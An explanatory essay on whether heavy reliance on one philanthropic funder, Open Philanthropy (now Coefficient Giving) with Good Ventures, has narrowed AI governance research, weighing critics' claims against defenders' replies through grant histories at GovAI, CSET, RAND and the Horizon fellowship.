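# Defenses of concentrated philanthropic funding in AI governance research

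## The main funder and the charge that it narrowed the field

AI governance research is the study of the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Researchers ask, for example, what a government should require before a company releases a powerful model, or how the law should treat software that discriminates. They work mostly in universities, think tanks and small nonprofits.

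Since the mid-2010s, much of the philanthropic money for AI governance research has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They hold the money in a foundation, Good Ventures, and a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), advises them on where to give it. Critics say that dependence on this one source has narrowed the range of questions and views in the field.

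### What the funder wanted from the field

Open Philanthropy set out its aims for AI governance in late 2020 in Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. It would concentrate on work likely to improve outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition specifies the scale of the impact but not the technology, so AI can qualify without matching humans at everything. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a small set of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause a large, unintended war. But plenty of real harms fall below this threshold, such as those from a hiring tool, which can wrong a great many people by screening out qualified applicants.

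The organisation started there partly because of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use reason and evidence to help others as much as possible. Many of them rank catastrophe from AI among the most important problems. The organisation's founders and many of its early employees sympathised with the movement, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the early case for focusing on AI rested on a low probability of a very big outcome.

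Funding such research also had a precedent. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on loose nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then wrote the law that paid for dismantling much of the Soviet arsenal. Muehlhauser cited this as an example of how beneficial technology governance can be, but said he was not claiming that AI closely resembles nuclear weapons.

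It was hard to know which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", and it matters a great deal to a funder that reasons in expected values. His example is a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of that 40 percent is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, and the grant is no longer worth making.

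A funder that thinks this way will pass over many policy goals that other people consider plainly good, and will spend a lot on finding out which goals are good. Open Philanthropy did roughly this. It funded research on how AI might develop and which goals to pursue, and work on the few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced system is safe. It also funded scholarships, career advice and new institutions to bring able people into the field, as well as training and advice for governments and companies.

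Muehlhauser conceded that relatively few people in AI governance shared the focus on transformative AI. He thought this was understandable, since the issues are speculative and lie beyond most people's planning horizon. Open Philanthropy would fund people with no interest in transformative AI to work on more immediate problems, so long as it believed the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. Grantees therefore did not have to share the funder's beliefs, but the funder still judged the likely effect of their work.

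### How the money moves

*Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, explains that Good Ventures holds the money but has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving employs the people who study problems, look for projects and recommend grants. The arrangement began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities, and GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June of that year. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are separate in law and staffing, but their leadership overlaps because Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation's role for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

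Good Ventures sometimes declines projects that its advisers think outstanding, and the advisers may then take those projects to other funders. By October 2025 the advisers were working with more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). These donors receive a list of suggestions and decide for themselves. A practical reason for keeping their gifts separate was that a group working on European policy, for example, gains from having visibly European backers.

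In November 2025 the organisation changed its name and turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) described the change as a return to its original plan to advise many donors, which it had postponed until it had enough staff to handle Good Ventures' own giving. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, gave a less flattering account, reporting that a run of critical articles had bothered the organisation and that it had hired experienced political communications staff. Both accounts may well be true.

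### How much money, and what share

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), the investigation that most later critics cite. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also listed some of Open Philanthropy's larger grants. OpenAI received $30 million in 2017 for work on safety. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology policy think tank, received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, a much older policy institute, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI.

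The annual totals have since grown very large, but they cover AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Governance research can be only part of these sums, which also fund technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field). The organisation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new body for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

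Good Ventures does not provide all of the $1 billion for AI grants in 2026 either. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) attributes over $200 million of that to other donors, so Good Ventures provided roughly four-fifths. If AI grants divide similarly, Good Ventures would pay about $800 million of the 2026 total, but this is an extrapolation from the figures for all causes.

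The best available estimate of the main funder's share comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer within effective altruism who had just helped another fund choose its grants. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd estimated in December 2024 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. For organisations that could get its money, the proportion was often 80 percent, which Todd called "an extreme degree of centralisation". Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of philanthropy for AI safety, and wrote that other donors could correct its blind spots.

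"More than half" is still an informed guess. Coefficient Giving put philanthropic spending on climate at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent. The $168 million may leave out policy grants that Todd counted, and the two estimates may define AI safety differently. Both exclude government and company spending.

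Evidence about governance research in particular comes mostly from individual institutions. Bordelon wrote that CSET drew almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. CSET's spokesperson said only that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and that CSET chose its own projects. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found several well-funded new policy groups in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism and some backed by Moskovitz. Good Ventures seems to have been the largest philanthropic backer of governance research concerned with catastrophic risk. It is much less clear whether it dominates AI governance research more broadly, including work by law faculties, civil rights groups and government bodies.

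### The charge

At full strength the argument has three steps:

1. One source supplies most of the field's money.
2. The people who depend on that money come to share the source's priorities.
3. Questions outside those priorities get less work than they otherwise would.

Recipients can drift towards the funder's view without being told to. Grantmakers tend to see applicants who already agree with them as more promising. Applicants know this and shape their proposals accordingly, and students who take the funder's scholarships become the next round of applicants. Some of the funder's own documents fit this account. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invites projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI", so a scholar of welfare fraud algorithms can see that the money is meant for other work. An Open Philanthropy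 document of August 2022, which Bordelon found, described the congressional fellowship as open to candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so it is weak evidence of a filter on belief and better evidence of which interests the programme hoped to attract.

The best-known statements of the charge come from two computer scientists whom Bordelon interviewed. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and the erosion of privacy. Raji described the people around Open Philanthropy as "so homogenous in their ideology" and said this made them better coordinated. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a co-author of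 the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared that fear. Venkatasubramanian called effective altruism's early outreach to university students "a smart move", because the views students adopt at that stage stay with them for a long time. Venkatasubramanian also argued that Congress spends so little time on technology that advocates get "one shot", and the issue that gets it crowds out all the others.

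Both were talking mainly about policymakers, and their point needs further argument before it applies to research. A senator's time is fixed, but a research field can grow, and a new grant for one question may fund someone who would never have worked on another. The money would crowd out other research only if it drew away people who would have studied other things or changed what young researchers regard as a serious question. Either could happen, but neither quotation shows that it has.

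Academic studies come closer to describing how the main funder might narrow the field. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a set of people with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. They describe how members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. On this account, a newcomer can find friends, reading, a job and a standard of good work within the same community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes effective altruism as heavily influencing the direction of AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk may have given up some of academia's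 strengths when they built a separate intellectual world.

These works are better evidence of convergence than of one funder having caused it. The injection of money that Ahmed and colleagues single out in their introduction came from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, not from Good Ventures. If a shared culture explains most of the convergence, a second foundation with staff from the same circle might have made much the same grants.

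Critics inside effective altruism mostly accept that AI could be catastrophic, but object to one funder judging what to do about it. Todd guessed that organisations in the categories Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital, and so faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the funder's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. These writers would like more funders, and they also worry about good safety work that the main funder misjudges.

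Critics often make two other complaints alongside this one. Some of Bordelon's sources saw a conflict of interest in the funder's ties to AI companies, which include Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Tani reports that people who want faster AI development see the same money as a way to buy alarm about AI. Either complaint could be right even if the field were very varied, so neither bears directly on whether it has narrowed.

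The charge also assumes, though its critics seldom say so, that several funders would have chosen more widely than one. Defenders of the funder have four replies, each to a different part of the argument. They answer the complaint that one source dominates by saying that hardly anyone else was willing to pay, so the field would not exist without this funder. They reject the claim that recipients come to share the funder's priorities, saying that grantees set their own agendas. They answer the claim that other questions get too little research by saying that the funder pays for dissent, including research whose premises it rejects. Finally, they dispute the assumption that more deciders would have meant more variety, arguing that one decider backs unusual ideas better than a committee does.

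## The reply that the field would not exist without one funder

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI because it thought other donors were neglecting the subject. Its defenders build their first reply on the same reasoning. The argument has three premises:

1. Almost nobody else would have paid for this research.
2. A field with one main funder is better than no field.
3. The funder came to dominate because other donors stayed away, not because it shut them out.

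If the field could not have existed without its one funder, it seems odd to blame that funder for the concentration. Whether other donors would have funded the work, and why they didn't, are factual questions that grant records from 2015 to 2022 partly answer. Anyone who values the research would find it hard to deny that one funder is better than none, but the critics are not asking for the field to have no funders.

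### Why Open Philanthropy expected to be alone

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for the organisation. Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, tractability (whether useful work is possible) and neglectedness (how little money and effort others already give them). Karnofsky considered AI risk highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists. A few organisations were working on it, most of them connected to effective altruism, and he believed that some could use substantially more money.

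Few donors were likely to fund this work. Elon Musk had paid for most of an early grant programme but was now putting his time and a lot of money into OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale that focused on the risks of advanced AI. Governments were interested but seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors either gave less or cared about other parts of the problem.

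The existing organisations were small. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives budgets for two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, took in $1.24 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the long-term prospects of civilisation, had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013.

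Karnofsky later explained the lack of interest in a podcast interview, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to worry about very unlikely worst cases. A foundation can worry about them because it has no voters or shareholders to answer to. He added that Open Philanthropy tended to look for things it felt no other funder was in a position to do.

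As a working rule, the organisation hesitated to fund anything that looked like a good fit for another funder. It reasoned that its money would probably either arrive slightly before the other funder's and so change very little, or pay for something the other funder had turned down for good reasons.

A donor that follows this rule and chooses well will end up dominating the fields it funds, because it picks fields that other funders neglect. So Open Philanthropy's very large share of the money is not, on its own, a sign that it pushed anyone out. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the reply, though it depends on the funder having judged correctly that others were absent. Karnofsky wrote that the case that the field was neglected was "fairly strong" but left "plenty of room for doubt", since several well-funded AI companies and many researchers had said they wanted to reduce the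 risks and might end up covering everything Open Philanthropy planned to do.

### Who else was paying

At least three other sources put serious money into the area between 2015 and 2017.

Musk's funding came first. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July FLI announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Many of the projects were in computer science, but one team would study how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial, another would study how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control, and Oxford and Cambridge would open a joint centre on AI policy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives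 the centre's share as $1.5 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was to direct the centre, said it would concentrate on the strategic implications of very powerful AI and on possible policy responses, which is the kind of research the reply says nobody else would fund.

Open Philanthropy contributed to the same competition. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records a grant of $1,186,000 in August 2015. Musk's donation for that round was capped at $6 million, and applicants had asked for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the additional projects would have received money from the competition without its grant. It thought it relatively likely that some would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. The estimate is useful because the funder made it at the time, about particular projects, with no critics to answer. It supports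 a weaker claim than "almost nobody else would have paid".

The next funder was the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. In December 2015 it gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the long-term safety of AI was at the core of the project, but that its remit extended beyond catastrophic risks to nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The grant would create about ten postdoctoral jobs. At £1 million a year, it was larger than the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget two years earlier. The trust had no particular commitment to AI, and Cambridge's proposal was a response to its general request for bold ideas.

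The largest of the three was the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Omidyar Network announced it in *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (January 2017) with $27 million in funding: $10 million each from Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) gives a total of $26 million and does not list Pallotta. Between 2017 and 2022 the initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, who worked on misinformation, privacy, criminal justice, health and armed conflict, among other subjects.

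These pledges total slightly more than $50 million and were made when Open Philanthropy had only begun to spend on AI. The money paid for technical work, software, journalism and teaching as well as governance research. Still, more than one donor was clearly interested in the area by early 2017.

The balance changed quickly. Open Philanthropy's $55 million for the launch of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, was more than all three pledges combined. The earlier donors mostly left of their own accord. Musk moved on to OpenAI, FLI's awards lasted three years at most, and the initiative spent its money and closed. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have excluded them. In 2015 it had added money to another donor's programme, and four years later it was sharing costs with the initiative. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) acknowledge money from both the initiative and Good Ventures in *Artificial Intelligence*,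 a survey of what Americans think about AI.

### Which field would not exist

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "field". AI governance research includes work on biased sentencing software, facial recognition, data protection and online misinformation, as well as on how to govern AI that might cause a global catastrophe. The research on catastrophe has had very different funders from the rest.

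The initiative's spending makes it fairly clear that its donors were willing to pay for AI governance but had different problems in mind from Open Philanthropy. It gave $250,000, about 1 percent of what it awarded, to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then an Oxford group and one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees in this area. It gave another $252,291 to the Leverhulme centre, but for workshops and research on making algorithms interpretable, partly in response to European data protection law. The ACLU of Massachusetts received $500,000 for a campaign on face surveillance.

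The broader field also found further money without much help from Good Ventures. Etulain and colleagues report that The Markup, a news outlet that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000 in seed funding from the initiative and had raised $25 million by April 2019. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, moved to Stanford with several years of support from the Ford Foundation. A small workshop on fairness in machine learning received $166,714 and grew into a conference. One organiser credited it with making the subject respectable in technical fields that had ignored it.

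The reply is false for AI governance research in general, but it is much closer to the truth for research concerned with catastrophe. This narrower claim also fits Muehlhauser's remark that few people in AI governance shared the funder's focus.

Muehlhauser also listed work he thought had already improved the odds of a good outcome, usually by a very small amount. He included work regardless of why it was done or whether Open Philanthropy had funded it. The list covers papers on how rivals might cooperate on AI, Richard Danzig's writing on avoiding accidents during a technological race, MacroPolo's data on the AI workforce, several reports from OpenAI, and a seminar series for congressional staff. Some of this work would presumably exist without Open Philanthropy.

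Much of the work on Muehlhauser's list might not exist without Open Philanthropy. CSET and the Wilson Center, which ran the seminars, were both grantees. So was 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that interviewed Karnofsky on its podcast. Open Philanthropy had also funded two of the papers on how to gain confidence in AI systems. The list may include so many grantees because hardly anyone else was producing this kind of work, or because a grantmaker knows its own grantees' work best and tends to like it, which is why it funded them. The list doesn't show which explanation matters more.

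Judging by the early grants, I think some research on governing catastrophic AI would have existed without this funder: the Cambridge centre, the Oxford and Cambridge policy centre, a small GovAI, and scattered papers by people who came to the subject through defence or computer science. Fewer people could have made a career of it, though. The evidence supports the claim that the field would be much smaller, but it doesn't show that there would be no field.

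### Why a bigger field can be more concentrated

Even if the stronger claim were true, we would still not know how the funder's money shaped what people study. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that without the funder, researchers would run 20 projects, two on each of 10 topics. With the funder, they run 100 projects, 70 on three topics that the funder favours and 30 spread over 12 others.

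| | Without the funder | With the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 20 | 100 |
| Topics | 10 | 15 |
| Share of projects on the three largest topics | 30% | 70% |
| Average projects on each remaining topic | 2 | 2.5 |

The field now covers five more topics, but the top three account for a much larger share of it, so defenders and critics can both cite accurate figures.

Economists often combine the two facts in one figure. They square each topic's share of the projects, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same concentration. Without the funder, each of the ten topics has a share of 0.1, so the squares total 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the figure is 10. With the funder, each favoured topic has a share of about 0.233 and each of the others 0.025, so the squares total roughly 0.163 + 0.008 = 0.171 and the figure falls to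 about 5.9. Although nobody has stopped studying any topic, the field has narrowed by about two-fifths on this measure.

The example also supports the defenders' case, because topics outside the funder's priorities get slightly more work, 2.5 projects each instead of 2. Those topics could still lose out if the favoured ones drew researchers away. For example, if ten of the 70 favoured projects employed people who would otherwise have worked on the remaining topics, those topics would have lost ten projects. But a high share for the top three is not evidence that this has happened.

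Most critics, however, are comparing one large funder with several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a handful of foundations would together have paid for 60 projects, three on each of 20 topics. The single funder then gives the field 40 more projects and five fewer topics. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the extra projects are and which topics are missing, not on whether the single funder is better than nothing.

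If the funder really was alone at the start, its preferences mattered more. In 2016 Karnofsky ranked the misuse of AI and accidents above lost jobs and rising inequality. He expected economic harm to arrive gradually, to be less extreme and to be somewhat less neglected. He also thought that regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and was interested in funding credible analysis of whether governments should intervene, "even if it meant simply making the case against such things". These were reasonable positions, and Karnofsky said that he could easily change his mind about the priority of economic risks. But if one organisation pays for nearly everything, its head's tentative ranking can determine what a whole group of young researchers works on, whereas in a field with five funders it would have been one opinion among several.

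Favoring neglected topics gives some protection against this. A funder that looks for what others ignore should move on when a topic becomes crowded, and so spread its money over time. But Open Philanthropy also weighed importance, which it measured mostly by the stakes of transformative AI, so a question can stay badly neglected because the funder thinks too little depends on it.

### What the Olin Foundation built

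American law and economics is an older case of a field that relied heavily on one donor. Its scholars use economic theory to predict how legal rules affect behaviour and to judge which rules work best. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative foundation that closed in 2005, spent decades paying for research centres, fellowships and workshops at Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other law schools. People at Open Philanthropy knew this history. Wiblin and Harris list Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* among the works that came up in their conversation with Karnofsky.

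Law and economics began well before the Olin Foundation became a major supporter. Ronald Coase published "The Problem of Social Cost", one of the field's founding papers, in 1960, and Guido Calabresi was applying economics to accident law at about the same time. Olin used its money to turn an interest shared by a few scholars into a permanent part of many of the best law schools. AI governance seems, from the early grants, to have developed in a similar way, with the main funder greatly enlarging something that others had begun.

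The foundation also cared about where the research would lead. James Piereson, who ran it, told the *New York Times* in 2005 that he had seen law and economics as a way into the law schools, because economic analysis tends to have a conservative influence. A dean could accept the money in good faith and hire excellent people while still helping to carry out the foundation's plan for the profession.

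Law schools hired the scholars as permanent professors and paid their salaries from ordinary university income, so law and economics survived the foundation's closure. The field also came to include other views. In 1998 Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler published "A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics", which replaced the usual assumption of rational, self-interested actors with findings from psychology. Scholars in the field now argue for regulation as well as against it.

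This history supports the defenders, because early dependence on one donor with strong opinions did not permanently determine the conclusions of law and economics. But the field took a long time to diversify, and that probably depended on tenure, which lets professors displease a foundation that funds their university without losing their jobs. Many of the groups that study catastrophic risk from AI are think tanks and small nonprofits that need their grants renewed every few years and have no tuition income. I would not expect this research to diversify in the same way unless more of it moves into permanent university posts or finds several other backers. One field's history is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how law and economics would have developed with three foundations funding it from the start.

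### Whether the reply still holds in 2026

Karnofsky was describing a field in which two of the main organisations each operated on roughly $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit roughly $1 billion to AI in a single year.

Later events support the reply in one respect. If Todd's estimate of the funder's share is right, no other donor had come close to matching Good Ventures by the end of 2024, after almost a decade of growing public attention. Coefficient Giving has also been recruiting other donors, which suggests that it doesn't want to be the field's only funder.

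But the reason other donors stay away may have changed. In 2016 no funder dominated work on AI risk, so none could have deterred others. A foundation considering the area today sees a specialist organisation with a very large budget and a staff that has studied the subject for years. If it follows Open Philanthropy's own rule about hesitating to fund what suits someone else, it will take its money elsewhere. The funder became dominant because other donors neglected the field, and its dominance could now be part of the reason they still do. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Interviews with foundations that considered funding AI work and decided against it would be a good start.

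The newer donors are also only a partial answer. They decide for themselves, but 20 donors choosing from Coefficient Giving's list of suggestions will probably make more similar choices than 20 donors who each look for projects on their own.

The reply does not apply to organisations whose work the main funder declines to support, since they cannot owe their existence to a funder that does not pay them.

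Defenders could make a better case in 2026 by arguing grant by grant, as Open Philanthropy did with the FLI competition in 2015. Open Philanthropy asked which projects would have gone unfunded, admitted that some would have found money elsewhere, and explained why it contributed anyway. A similar estimate for a new $10 million grant would be better evidence of the funder's present role than the shortage of donors ten years ago.

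## The reply that grantees set their own agendas

One funder could supply most of a field's money without narrowing the field, so long as the money did not affect what people studied. Defenders of Open Philanthropy say this is roughly what happened, because it picks capable people and then lets them decide which questions to ask and what to conclude.

The head of one grantee has called its relationship with Open Philanthropy "really hands-off". That could describe anything from an unrestricted gift to a project that the funder designed and left someone else to run, so the reply should be checked against particular grants.

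### What a funder can decide

The table runs from the least directed kind of grant to the most directed.

| Kind of grant | What the funder decides | What the recipient decides |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Which organisation to back, how much to give, whether to renew | Which projects to run and whom to hire |
| Money at a leader's discretion | Which person within an institution controls the money | What to spend it on |
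| A named project | Whether a proposed piece of work is worth paying for | The idea, the methods and the findings |
| A call for proposals | The topics and the criteria, before anyone applies | Which project to propose, the methods and the findings |
| Active grantmaking | Which gap matters, roughly what would fill it, and who should run the project | How to carry it out, and often part of the design |

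The funder chooses a subject before hearing from the recipient only in a call for proposals or active grantmaking. None of these arrangements normally gives the funder control over findings. A researcher may therefore be free to reach any conclusion about a question the funder chose.

Open Philanthropy's July 2024 call for AI governance proposals was a fairly mild form of direction. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, listed six subject areas, including law, international governance and policies that AI companies could adopt. Anyone could apply, and staff would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects if they were relevant to catastrophic risk. Staff expected many strong applicants to disagree with them, but thought that familiarity with the funder's perspective would improve an applicant's chances.

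Applicants could also ask for general support, but the standard was higher than for a project. An organisation needed a record of success and had to show that its plans closely matched the work it had already done well. A new group would usually have had to start with a project.

### General support for GovAI

Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling about $13 million. Roughly three-quarters of that money was unrestricted general support. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million.

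The titles of these grants can mislead, though. GovAI planned to spend the June 2025 money on AI governance research and a "talent pipeline" for people entering the field. It had used the same words to describe both purposes of an earlier $2,537,600 grant that Open Philanthropy classed as field building. Open Philanthropy said GovAI intended to use its $450,000 of general support in 2020 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc, which sounds more like a project. In practice there may be little difference between general support and a broad project grant.

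GovAI received a narrow project grant of $50,532 for a workshop on compute governance, meaning policy that works through the chips and data centres that AI needs. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* gives the purpose as discussing ideas that could reduce existential risk from AI. The funder had approved the topic and the aim, but the experts at the workshop could still have decided that all the ideas were bad.

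With general support, the funder's one recurring decision is whether to renew. GovAI received unrestricted money in 2023, at least twice in 2024, and twice in the first half of 2025. Each grant left GovAI free to choose its projects, but the funder looked at the results again before long.

### CSET and the importance of its first director

CSET was guaranteed funding for longer, with a $55 million launch grant in January 2019 that covered five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The grant's broad purpose was to provide nonpartisan analysis and advice on emerging technologies and security, beginning with AI. In Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, CSET's spokesperson said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. She added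 that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI causes now as well as long-term risks.

The terms of the grant are consistent with her statement. But Open Philanthropy made it in large part because of the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET's plans if he left.

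Matheny left for a White House job in early 2021. Open Philanthropy had given $8 million that January, and in August it recommended another $38.92 million in general support over three years. (CSET put the later grant at $42 million, the figure Politico used.) Defenders can fairly point to this renewal, because Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET, with few restrictions, after the departure of the leader it had most wanted to back. But Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, came from the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised in 2019, so the change was a limited test of whether its support depended on who led CSET.

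### RAND and money at one person's discretion

Matheny later became president of RAND, where Open Philanthropy again funded his work. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, saying it was impressed by his work at CSET, in intelligence and in the White House. Matheny used the gift for a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

A larger gift for biosecurity came on the same terms. Bordelon reported it as $10 million, and Open Philanthropy as $14 million. According to Open Philanthropy, another $10.5 million followed in October 2023, and Matheny divided it among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million more for the same four purposes. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and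 Security Policy Center* lists a further $6 million, which Matheny put into that centre. Together these gifts come to at least $38.5 million.

The gift placed very few restrictions on Matheny. RAND does much of its research under contract for government clients who specify the work, so discretionary money probably gave him, as its president, more freedom than usual. His spending on the China centre and the graduate school also suggests that he did not use the gift only for research on AI catastrophe. But the funder had still chosen to let Matheny's priorities, rather than those of others at RAND, direct the money, so an economist there who wanted to study wages would have had to persuade him.

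RAND's spokesperson told Bordelon that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Bordelon had asked about Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who in April 2023 was circulating a plan to require licences for advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. The spokesperson said Alstott had kept the plan confidential because it was unfinished, and Alstott stressed that it was not a RAND report.

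The plan and the first gift date from the same month, but this is poor evidence that the money produced the plan. Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, and both took catastrophic risk seriously before the gift. A simpler explanation is that Open Philanthropy funded an institution whose leader already agreed with it on the main point.

### How the Horizon fellowship began

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, who described a "really hands-off relationship", is its co-founder and director. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that he had no experience of running a nonprofit and no legal entity to run the programme through, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it.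 He said he ran it independently and had always planned to turn it into a separate organisation.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, gave Bordelon much the same account. He said Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

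The original recruiting material makes the programme look less detached from its funder. The programme carried the name of Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class. *Apply to the New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the aim as growing the community of people whose work connects American policy with the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. Applicants had to write a statement of motivation, and *Technology Policy Fellowship* quotes a prompt to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

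In *AMA The New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a question-and-answer session, the organisers said they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. They also said they would pay close attention to applicants' fit for policy work. The August 2022 document that Bordelon found similarly balanced shared interests with varied views.

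These documents don't contradict Zwetsloot or Levine. A person can care about catastrophic risk and think it unlikely, so a programme can look for interest in the risk without screening for belief that it is likely. Zwetsloot's team may also have made every selection itself. But anyone who read the prompt would have known whose goals to mention, even if nobody from Open Philanthropy read the answer.

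Fellows seem to have had a good deal of freedom once they arrived. They and their hosts chose the work. Zwetsloot's examples include Russian biotechnology research, technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity. Horizon's policy was to refuse money from donors who appeared to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship.

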